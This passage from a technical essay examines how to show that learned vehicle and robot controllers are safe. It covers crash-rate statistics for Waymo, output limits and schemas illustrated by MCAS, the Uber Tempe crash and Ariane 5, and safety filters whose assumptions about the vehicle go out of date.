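Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated town this way. They estimated that Autoware crashes once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for human drivers. Two of Autoware's faults illustrate Wayve's argument, although most of its planning software is hand-written, so the results are not evidence about learned controllers. In roundabouts, the car kept going when it had right of way and collided with drivers who didn't yield. At a junction, it stopped in the middle of a left turn to let through a car that was facing a red light, because the software that predicts other cars' movements didn't take traffic lights into account. The laps also exposed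 a bug that left the car stuck in a small roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed the bug.

The team gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users instead of simulated sensor data, so the results leave out crashes in which a car fails to detect something. They did check the simulated human drivers, whose crash rate of 2.93 per million miles is close to the real figure of 3.00. But that comparison covers only crashes among human drivers, so it doesn't establish that people would respond to a driverless car in the same way.

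### Dangerous scenarios written by a language model

If testers only want to find failures, they can skip the probabilities and construct dangerous scenarios directly. The difficulty is to keep them fair, since any controller will crash if another car appears one metre ahead. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, have a language model write each scenario in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. For a car ahead that brakes suddenly, the main conditions are:

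- The car ahead begins to brake between 0.8 and 2 seconds after the start, and brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second.
- The tested car would hit it if it did not react.
- The attack counts as visible once the braking has exceeded 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, and the tested car may respond 0.6 seconds after that.
- From then on, the tested car stays behind the other car, in its lane and clear of everyone else.

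A solver then changes recorded or simulated traffic as little as possible to satisfy the conditions. It first plans the attack against a car that does not react, then searches for a response that avoids the collision, as evidence that the test is fair.

Before the solver starts, an ordinary program called a type checker checks the draft against five rules. It rejects drafts that contain unknown quantities, speeds or accelerations the vehicles cannot reach, or attacks already present in the original traffic. Each condition must also name the one road user whose path it may change. Otherwise, the solver could satisfy the tested car's safety condition by moving the attacker out of the way. Finally, no condition on the tested car may refer to the attacker before the attack is visible. A draft that required the cars to stay apart for the whole five seconds would fail, because the tested car could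 then dodge an attack that had not begun.

Six language models wrote 698 first drafts, and the checker rejected 111 of them. When the team ran the rejected drafts anyway, 3 produced a valid scenario. After the models repaired those drafts in response to the errors the checker reported, 15 did. Programs that share no code with the specifications judged validity.

Even with the checker, only 152 of the 698 attempts succeeded. Like a schema, the checker excludes malformed drafts but not unsuitable ones. In most of the failures, a draft confined a vehicle to a stretch of road that the vehicle had to leave to carry out the attack. When the models wrote ordinary program code instead of formal specifications, 100 attempts succeeded. On the comparison the team fixed in advance, though, the formal language's advantage was only 4 percentage points (95 percent interval −8 to +14), so it may be due to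 chance.

Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in the valid scenarios than in the original traffic. When the team required harder braking, one planner failed in 57 percent of 82 scenarios, compared with 14 percent at the default setting, although a safe response existed every time. Training a planner on the generated scenarios lowered its failure rate. But nobody knows how often such situations occur on the road, so the percentages cannot be converted into a crash rate.

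### How many miles are enough

To measure a crash rate directly, a company has to drive. If events occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that makes this probability 5 percent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

A company that wants to show a rate below one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate in the United States, therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. A car with half the permitted rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 million miles without a death, so a good car can fail the test through bad luck.

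Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about aircraft software in the early 1990s. A common target for flight-critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The formula then requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. They also argued that running several versions of the software side by side doesn't solve the problem, because testers would need just as many hours to show that the versions fail independently.

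Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans die in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and they calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's own rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

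Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million by the end of June. The increase is close to 4 million miles a week, and at that rate the cars would drive 300 million miles in about a year and a half.

Researchers have also studied events more frequent than deaths. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a car that injured nobody in its first 800,000 miles would already have shown a lower rate. Drawing a conclusion about deaths from this requires assuming that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a person's. A learned controller might avoid most minor collisions, but the crashes it does have might be severe.

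### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
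|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–86%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human rates as exact, which matters little because people drive so many miles in these cities that their crash counts add almost no uncertainty. The intervals account only for chance variation, not for errors in the comparison itself.

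The method is the one used in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which covered 56.7 million miles. In its summary of that paper, Waymo reports 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The current figures, based on nearly five times the mileage, are 93 and 96 percent.

Waymo's smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, nearly half of its injury crashes, against 169 expected. Usually the other driver runs into the driverless car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from all American operators of driverless cars and found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck (95 percent interval 5 to 23), whereas for human drivers the numbers are equal.

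The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles through 2024 and all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, including many without injuries. Collision Repair Mag reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. With only 64 Waymo crashes, the same Poisson calculation gives an interval of 60 to 76 percent for that reduction.

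The results differ widely between cities. IIHS found that the rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco. For injury crashes in all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

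### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA calls the human safety bar "way too low". The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as old cars without automatic emergency braking. Insurance data address the part about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than recent models alone. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

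Police records also miss many human crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

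IIHS had the opposite problem because companies must report even minor contacts. Its researchers judged 22 percent of 736 reported crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. Jang had a language model apply a written rubric and got 27 percent, counting doubtful cases as serious enough. If the extra crashes were spread evenly, Waymo's rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, 61 percent below the human rate.

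Empty cars make driverless crashes look less severe. Jang found that nobody was on board in 52 percent of crashes in driverless operation. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 66 percent of those with human drivers and 28 percent of those with driverless cars. The driverless figure rises to 44 percent when only occupied cars are counted, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by as much as injuries.

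The record is also limited to Waymo's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds its cars are designed for. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Crash rates don't count dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It has had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such crashes is about 2.9 per 100 million miles. This bound also applies to fatal crashes alone, but it is well above the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

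The strongest driving record therefore belongs to Waymo, which rejects pure end-to-end driving and checks every planned trajectory with a separate layer. The record supports the claim that a company can demonstrate safety through behaviour, but it is no evidence that a car does not need rules. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

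### New software and unseen situations

Waymo's record combines many software releases, so a change for the worse could go unnoticed in it. Suppose the injury rate had doubled between April and June 2026. Those months contributed only about 51 million of the 271 million miles, so the overall reduction would have dropped from 82 to 79 percent, a change that is hard to distinguish from chance. Waymo publishes the data needed to compare quarters, and that comparison would show about 68 injury crashes instead of 34, but only after the additional people had been hurt.

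Before a release, evidence of its safety has to come from sources other than its crash record. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before every safety-relevant software update, new operating area or new vehicle platform. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the decision. The criteria feed into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo treats its crash record as a later test of whether this process predicts safety correctly.

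On this view, the record still counts as evidence when the software changes, because it shows how well the approval process worked for every earlier release. The argument is reasonable for small updates but weaker for a new kind of model or vehicle, on which the process has been tested less.

Testers also concede that simulators differ from roads. Waymo says there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, because simulation and human supervision can mask new situations. Simulation is still useful for studying crashes that are too rare to measure on the road. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its simulated driver avoided all of them when it replaced the car that had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other car. But people had caused these crashes, so the study could not uncover new kinds that only software would cause.

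Testing also cannot show that a failure never happens. For Prebet and colleagues' second highway network, verification exposed crashes that 1,000 clean runs in hard-braking traffic had missed. A tester can accept both results, because by the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean runs show only that the network crashes in fewer than about 0.3 percent of runs in that traffic. The number of dangerous states does not measure how often a car would enter one, and passengers care about how often they are likely to crash.

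This reply assumes that traffic stays like the traffic in the test. A move to a snowy city can turn a rare state into a common one. An attacker who knows one state where the network fails can create it on purpose, even if it is rare in ordinary driving.

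## Whether a permitted command can cause a crash and a forbidden one prevent it

A check on a controller's output can pass a command that leads to harm (a false acceptance) or block one that would have prevented it (a false refusal). Widening a fixed range causes more false acceptances, and narrowing it causes more false refusals. The example car's range of −3.5 to +2 m/s² produces both errors.

### A crash without a forbidden command

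With the obstacle 60 m ahead, the example car's network outputs an acceleration of zero, which is well inside the permitted range. If the network keeps outputting zero, the car reaches the obstacle after six commands, still at 20 m/s.

After one command, the car is 50 m from the obstacle and needs 57 m to stop, so even full braking from that point ends in an impact at 7 m/s (25 km/h). The state-dependent braking limit would have blocked the command. A fixed range, whatever its two constants, could block it only by excluding zero, which would also make the car brake on an empty road.

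### Settings that are safe only in some combinations

Suppose a network sets the two gains of a conventional cruise controller, which calculates the acceleration u from the speed error e (the target speed minus the actual speed):

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt

Kp determines how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, and Ki how strongly it reacts to the error accumulated so far. The actuator responds with a lag of 0.5 seconds, so the actual acceleration a follows the command according to 0.5 · a′ + a = u, where a prime means a rate of change. With a constant target speed, e′ = −a. Substituting this and differentiating once gives:

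0.5 · e‴ + e″ + Kp · e′ + Ki · e = 0

At the edge of stability, the error can oscillate as e = sin(ωt) without growing or dying away. The sine terms in the equation then cancel only if ω² = Ki, and the cosine terms only if Kp = 0.5 · ω², so Kp = 0.5 · Ki. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test for such equations, if both gains are positive, the oscillation dies away when Kp is larger than this and grows when it is smaller.

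Suppose the schema permits Kp from 0.1 to 2 and Ki from 0 to 1. The pair Kp = 0.2 and Ki = 0.8 is within both ranges, but with that Ki the controller needs a Kp above 0.4 to be stable. The speed swings around the target in cycles of about 7.3 seconds, and each swing is about 80 percent larger than the last. An error of 0.5 m/s grows to almost 3 m/s in 22 seconds.

Clipping every acceleration command to between −3.5 and +2 m/s² slows the growth of the swings in speed but doesn't stop it. Clipping has roughly the same effect as reducing both gains by the same factor, and stability depends only on their ratio.

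About one in twelve of the permitted pairs is unstable. JSON Schema, the Vehicle Signal Specification and AUTOSAR's data constraints cannot express the rule that separates them from the others, because it compares two fields. OCL can express it in one line:

```
context SpeedController
inv Stable: self.kp > 0.5 * self.ki
```

An Ada predicate can do the same. An engineer limited to separate ranges could exclude every unstable pair by raising the minimum Kp to just above 0.5, but this would also exclude stable pairs that make up about an eighth of what the old ranges permitted.

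Even the OCL rule is correct only for one actuator. If wear or a different brake system raises the lag to one second, stability requires Kp to exceed Ki, and the 0.5 in the rule is wrong. Somebody also has to derive the condition first, and nobody has a one-line formula for a drone with hundreds of interacting parameters.

### Drone autopilots with unstable settings in the manual

ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used autopilots for drones, let an operator change control parameters during flight. Their developers publish a permitted range for each parameter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *RVFuzzer*, tested whether a quadcopter flies stably throughout those ranges. Their program sends parameter changes to the autopilot software, which flies a simulated drone around a course with sharp turns. It then measures the average gap between the motion r that the controller aims for and the motion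 x that the drone achieves over a window of w seconds:

deviation = (1/w) · ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds

A gap that stays above a threshold counts as a failure, and so does straying from the planned route. The program searches for the value at which failures begin, assuming that a more extreme value won't make the drone stable again.

Eight days of testing revealed 89 bugs. Sixty-three were missing or faulty range checks, which a programmer can repair by enforcing the documented ranges. In the other 26, the documented range included values that led to failures, so a checker that enforced the range perfectly would still accept those values. One PX4 parameter has a documented range of 0 to 1, but the simulated drone became unstable at every value from 0.1 up.

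Some parameter ranges were nearly harmless until another setting changed, which is the same problem the cruise controller had with fewer parameters. PX4's maximum pitch rate limits how fast the drone may tip forwards or backwards. With the other parameters at their defaults, 0.4 percent of its range caused trouble. With two other pitch settings at high values, the share rose to 88 percent, and the highest safe value fell from 1,800 to 220 degrees per second.

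Whether a setting is safe also depends on the weather. No value of ArduPilot's limit on how far the drone may lean caused failures in calm air or medium wind, but values in 13 percent of its range did in strong wind. A drone with a low limit cannot lean far enough to hold its course against the gusts. In one simulated delivery with PX4, the parameter check accepted a low tilt limit from the documented range, but that limit kept the drone from turning around a tall building, and it never reached its destination.

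Kim and colleagues did all of this in simulation, and many of the failures were missed routes or wobbling flight rather than crashes. By publication, the developers had confirmed only 8 of the 87 new bugs. *ConTest*, a similar study of the same two autopilots, reports 253 input validation bugs, of which the vendors acknowledged 54. The exact counts are therefore uncertain. A plausible reason for the faulty ranges is that one fixed range has to serve different airframes, every combination of the other settings and any wind.

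### The Boeing 737 MAX

A limit on each command also does not limit how many commands follow. MCAS, a function in the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow. One activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor reading was still high. It had no limit on the total stabiliser movement across activations.

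If MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down by its limit of 2.5 degrees at each activation and the pilots undo 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 4 degrees further nose-down after four activations, although no activation exceeded the limit.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated more than 20 times, according to the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019). The captain countered it repeatedly, but after he handed over control, the first officer's corrections were too short to cancel the system's movements. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to KNKT, Boeing had considered repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation, because it assumed the pilots would restore the trim each time. Another 157 people died in March 2019 after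 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

MCAS was ordinary hand-written code, so the accidents are not evidence about neural networks. The gap in its limit would have been equally dangerous no matter what computed the commands. openpilot's steering limits have a similar gap because they permit further commands in the same direction.

A better fixed limit on MCAS could have removed much of the danger. In Boeing's redesign, MCAS activates only once per event and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Enforcing a limit on total movement requires the software to keep track of its earlier commands. Boeing also added a comparison between two sensors to address faulty readings.

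### Valid messages from language models

For a language model that issues tool calls, the schema is the fixed limit, and constrained decoding can enforce it completely. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measures how much this achieves using OrderBench, a benchmark in which a model reads a customer's request and writes a restaurant order as JSON. The menu has seven items, and each of the 300 requests has one correct answer that Li worked out in advance. Some requests are traps that the model should refuse or answer with a question, such as an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy.

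Li ran four open models on every request, once with the schema merely described in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it, for a total of 2,400 calls. These are the results with enforcement:

| Model | Message fits the schema | Order exactly right | Unsafe order accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
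| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

An order is unsafe if it conflicts with an allergy or diet, or if it includes something the restaurant doesn't offer. The last column understates the problem, because all the unsafe acceptances came from 150 of the 300 requests. Gemma accepted an unsafe order for 125 of those 150. GPT-OSS accepted none, but by the 3/n rule its true rate on such requests could be as high as 2 percent.

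Enforcement slightly reduced unsafe acceptances, from 13.3 to 8.3 percent for Llama and from 45.0 to 41.7 percent for Gemma, but made no detectable difference for the other two models.

A stricter schema might have prevented more unsafe acceptances. Li's schema limited quantities, but the models could still order a burger with pineapple, which is not on the menu. Of the 193 unsafe acceptances with enforcement, about 111 involved an item or an addition that the restaurant doesn't offer. A schema that listed the permitted additions for each dish would have made those messages impossible, though the model might still have picked a wrong entry from the list, as the models that wrote windscreen-wiper code did. The allergy cases are harder to prevent, because a rule relating two fields could reject satay for a customer with a peanut allergy only if the model had copied the allergy into the message.

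Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also separates format from content, using a public test of whether models call the right function with the right arguments. Enforcing a schema did not change the share of correct calls for two models whose calls were already well-formed. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5 to 100 percent and the share of correct calls from 52.0 to 57.5 percent.

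Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding made every output valid and also made some outputs correct, for example by forcing a model to write a price as a number instead of as text. But one task required a web search and then an email, and the smallest model made only the search call, with or without the constraint. That output was still valid because the schema required only at least one call. Another small model made both calls with every parameter present, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

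The example car crashes because of an omission much like the missing email. A schema can require a field, but someone has to know in advance that the situation needs it.

### Robots that identify the right object and reach for another

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, examined how a robot's instructions are turned into movement. They kept the camera image and the robot's position fixed and changed only the instruction, for instance from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". One model, Qwen2.5-VL, extracted the target object into a structured record, which the paper calls a schema, and another, OpenVLA, produced the robot arm's movement.

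They then compared the direction the arm moved with the directions to the requested object and a competing one. In 600 cases where the instruction described the object by its position, the record named the right object in 575. In 264 of those, the arm moved towards the wrong object or in a direction that favoured neither.

The result is evidence against treating a correct record of intent as a sign of a correct action. It isn't evidence against range checks, because this schema records what the instruction means and doesn't limit the output. The arm's initial direction is a weak test of success, since it covers a single step and ignores the grip and possible collisions, but in simulated runs of 20 steps, arms that started in the right direction got closer to the requested object.

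The percentages for restaurant orders and tabletop robots depend on the models, prompts and tasks, and most of the language models are small, so these figures don't predict how often a driving system would err. A car's controller also sends a new command every few hundredths of a second and can correct a mistake with the next one, whereas an order is a single message. But the cause of the failure is the same in driving. A check that receives only the message has no information about the obstacle on the road, just as it has none about the allergy in the customer's request.

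### What it costs to block more

Jin and colleagues also measured both kinds of error for software that decides whether the robot should move at all. They tested it on normal instructions and on 300 invalid ones, such as unusually worded prohibitions and requests for impossible actions. One version prompted Qwen to decide directly whether to proceed. Another filled in the structured record and applied rules to it.

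| Check | Invalid instructions passed | Normal instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 13.0% | 1.8% |
| Rules applied to the record | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| Hybrid | 0% | 7.8% |

The hybrid stops every invalid instruction but blocks about one normal instruction in thirteen. Blocking a normal instruction wastes some time when a robot is tidying a table, but it can cause a crash in a moving car.

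Suppose the example car's network first recognises the obstacle at 40 m instead of 60 m, perhaps because a pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van. At 20 m/s, the car needs 57 m to stop at 3.5 m/s² but only 25 m at 8 m/s², which good tyres can achieve on a dry road. The network outputs −8, but the limit changes this to −3.5, as it would any braking command strong enough to stop the car in time, and the car hits the pedestrian at 39 km/h.

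The table gives the speed at impact if the car starts braking at each distance:

| Distance to the obstacle | Braking at 3.5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 50 m | 25 km/h | Stops in time |
| 40 m | 39 km/h | Stops in time |
| 30 m | 50 km/h | Stops in time |
| 20 m | 58 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 10 m | 65 km/h | 56 km/h |

At distances between 25 m and 57 m, the braking limit causes a crash that hard braking would have prevented. Below 25 m, braking cannot prevent a crash, but hard braking still makes it less severe.

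### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been travelling at 45 mph, or 20 m/s, the same speed as the example car.

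Uber's software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and the human operator had a chance to take over. After that second, if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, braking less hard than it would have for a collision it could still prevent. The software never used maximum braking just to make a crash less severe.

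The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, suppressed braking for one second and then began the gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

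The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. To stop within that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s². This is above Uber's limit of 7, but below the 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) that police determined the car could achieve on that stretch of road. A rough calculation, which assumes that the brakes respond instantly, gives the following speeds at the point of impact:

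| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 63 km/h |
| Immediate braking within both of Uber's limits | About 54 km/h |
| 7 m/s² at once | 28 km/h |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops less than 2 m short |

Real brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up pressure, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. The limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered more than the 7 m/s² limit on how hard the car could brake. Because braking had to increase gradually, the car would have reached 7 m/s² only at about the moment of impact, so raising that limit alone would have made almost no difference.

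These limits were only the last in a series of failures. When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 107 m away and could have stopped by braking at less than 2 m/s². The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor and concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

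Uber suppressed braking because its software raised false alarms, each of which could have made the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression can be reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with a rule that forbade braking when the only purpose was to reduce the force of a crash.

### Ariane 5

A range limit can also reject a correct value. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software in the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. The software tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold.

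The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the number stayed within range. Ariane 5 gained speed faster, so the number exceeded the limit and the conversion raised an error. The specification required the unit to shut down after such an error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

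The number that the software rejected was accurate, and the rocket was flying as planned. The number was also no longer needed, because the calculation served to align the unit before launch and the designers had left it running. If the software had clipped the value to 32,767 and continued, the rocket would very probably have survived the error.

The engineers had protected four of seven vulnerable conversions, leaving the other three unprotected to save processor time and because they expected those values to stay small. The limit came from an internal data type chosen for storage, so Ariane 5 is not a direct test of limits on actuator commands, but it does show that an out-of-range value does not prove a fault. The value may be right and the range out of date, in which case the outcome depends on what the system does after rejecting the value. A laboratory instrument can shut down until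 someone inspects it, but a rocket in flight needs its measurements in every cycle.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of fixed limits can answer that the limits are meant to cap how large a single error can be and how fast it can grow, so that a person or another system has time to step in. They were not meant to prevent crashes. On this view, it is unfair to fault an acceleration range of −3.5 to +2 m/s² for not accounting for an obstacle.

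The unstable cruise controller supports the reply. The speed takes about 20 seconds to swing by 3 m/s, and an attentive driver will notice and switch the system off. MCAS supports it in part. The stabiliser moved slowly enough for the Lion Air captain to counter one activation after another, but that couldn't protect the aircraft from an error that kept recurring. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Ariane 5 had nobody on board to step in, and its backup failed in the same way.

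The example car at 60 m is the harder case for defenders of fixed limits. The limit caps how much the controller can change the car's speed, but the car is already moving at 20 m/s. A fixed limit therefore works well against commands that disturb a safe situation, such as a sudden swerve on an empty road, but does little in a dangerous situation where the error is to keep the same speed and course.

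For braking, the two purposes conflict. Suppose another car follows the example car 10 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 6 m/s². If a false alarm makes the example car brake at 8 m/s² for one second and then hold its speed, the follower hits it at a relative speed of 23 km/h. If the limit reduces the braking to 3.5 m/s², the gap never falls below 5 m. The limit therefore prevents this crash, but it also leads to the fatal collision with the pedestrian at 40 m. Which setting does less harm depends on how many false alarms the perception system raises for every real emergency, and the schema doesn't include that ratio.

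Carmakers commonly keep ordinary speed control within gentle limits and let a separate emergency braking system, with its own sensors, brake much harder, so they don't have to choose a single limit. The Volvo that Uber modified came with such a system, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar might have interfered with Uber's own. Volvo's simulations suggest that the system might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and changed its own software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when a collision was unavoidable.

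## Whether the assumptions and the checking software hold in the real vehicle

The guarantee for the example car's safety filter depends on facts about the car. With its conditions written out, it reads:

*If the car moves as the equations describe, its brakes deliver at least 3.5 m/s², and measurement errors and disturbances stay within their stated bounds, then a car that starts with enough room to stop never hits the obstacle.*

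Every guarantee from a state-dependent limit depends on certain conditions. If one of them is false, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the car. The checking software can also be wrong, in which case it enforces a different rule from the one the engineers wrote.

### Brakes weaker than the filter assumes

Suppose the example car's brakes deliver only 3.0 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car needs 66.7 m to stop, and the obstacle is 60 m away. The filter still assumes braking of 3.5 m/s², so it calculates a stopping distance of 57.1 m and classifies the situation as safe. If the network commands acceleration, the filter instead commands −2.47 m/s² for the first half-second, as before, and then full braking. The car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (26 km/h), although the filter's software has worked as designed.

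A filter with the correct figure would start restricting the car's acceleration at 83.75 m. The filter with the outdated figure starts at 73.25 m, so it permits full acceleration between those two points.

An extra 250 kg of passengers and luggage can reduce braking by this much. A braking force of 5,250 newtons slows a 1,500 kg car at 3.5 m/s². With the added load, the car slows at only 3.0 m/s² if the brakes can't apply more force.

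### A filter linked to the vehicle's other models

Engineers may know that a vehicle has changed and still forget to update its filter. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) treat the filter as one of several engineering models and link it to the others, so that a change in the vehicle's mass or brakes triggers a filter update.

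They tested the idea on a simulated unicycle, a simple vehicle model that moves in whatever direction it faces. The controller sets a forward or braking force and a turning rate, and the vehicle has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles in random positions. For each obstacle, the filter enforces:

(distance to the obstacle's edge) − m·v²/(2F) ≥ 0

Here m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the maximum braking force. This is the example car's stopping rule with F/m in place of 3.5 m/s². If the network's command would break such a condition, or use up the margin too quickly, the filter sends the nearest command that does neither.

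The team trained five versions of the network for two million steps each with the filter active, a braking force of 2 and a mass of 1. They then varied the braking and accelerating forces between 0.5 and 3.5, and the mass between 0.4 and 1.6. They ran each network for 100 episodes at every setting.

With the outdated filter, the vehicle collided mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. Halving the braking force doubles the stopping distance, so the outdated filter leaves only half the room the vehicle needs. If the brakes are stronger or the vehicle is lighter, the outdated filter is just more cautious than necessary. After the team updated the filter's parameters, the vehicle had no collisions at any setting.

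The update also affected how well the vehicle did its task. With weak brakes, the corrected filter required more room and intervened more often. With strong brakes, it gave the network more freedom, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Training the network further helped when the accelerating force was high but made little difference otherwise. Stolz and colleagues attribute this partly to the task being simple and expect larger effects in more complex vehicles.

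The theory predicts no collisions in this experiment, because the simulation had no disturbances and used the same equations as the filter. The update also received the true braking force and mass directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore shows the value of passing on a known change, such as a new brake supplier. If the brakes wear gradually, someone must first determine how much braking force remains.

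### Why matching files are not enough

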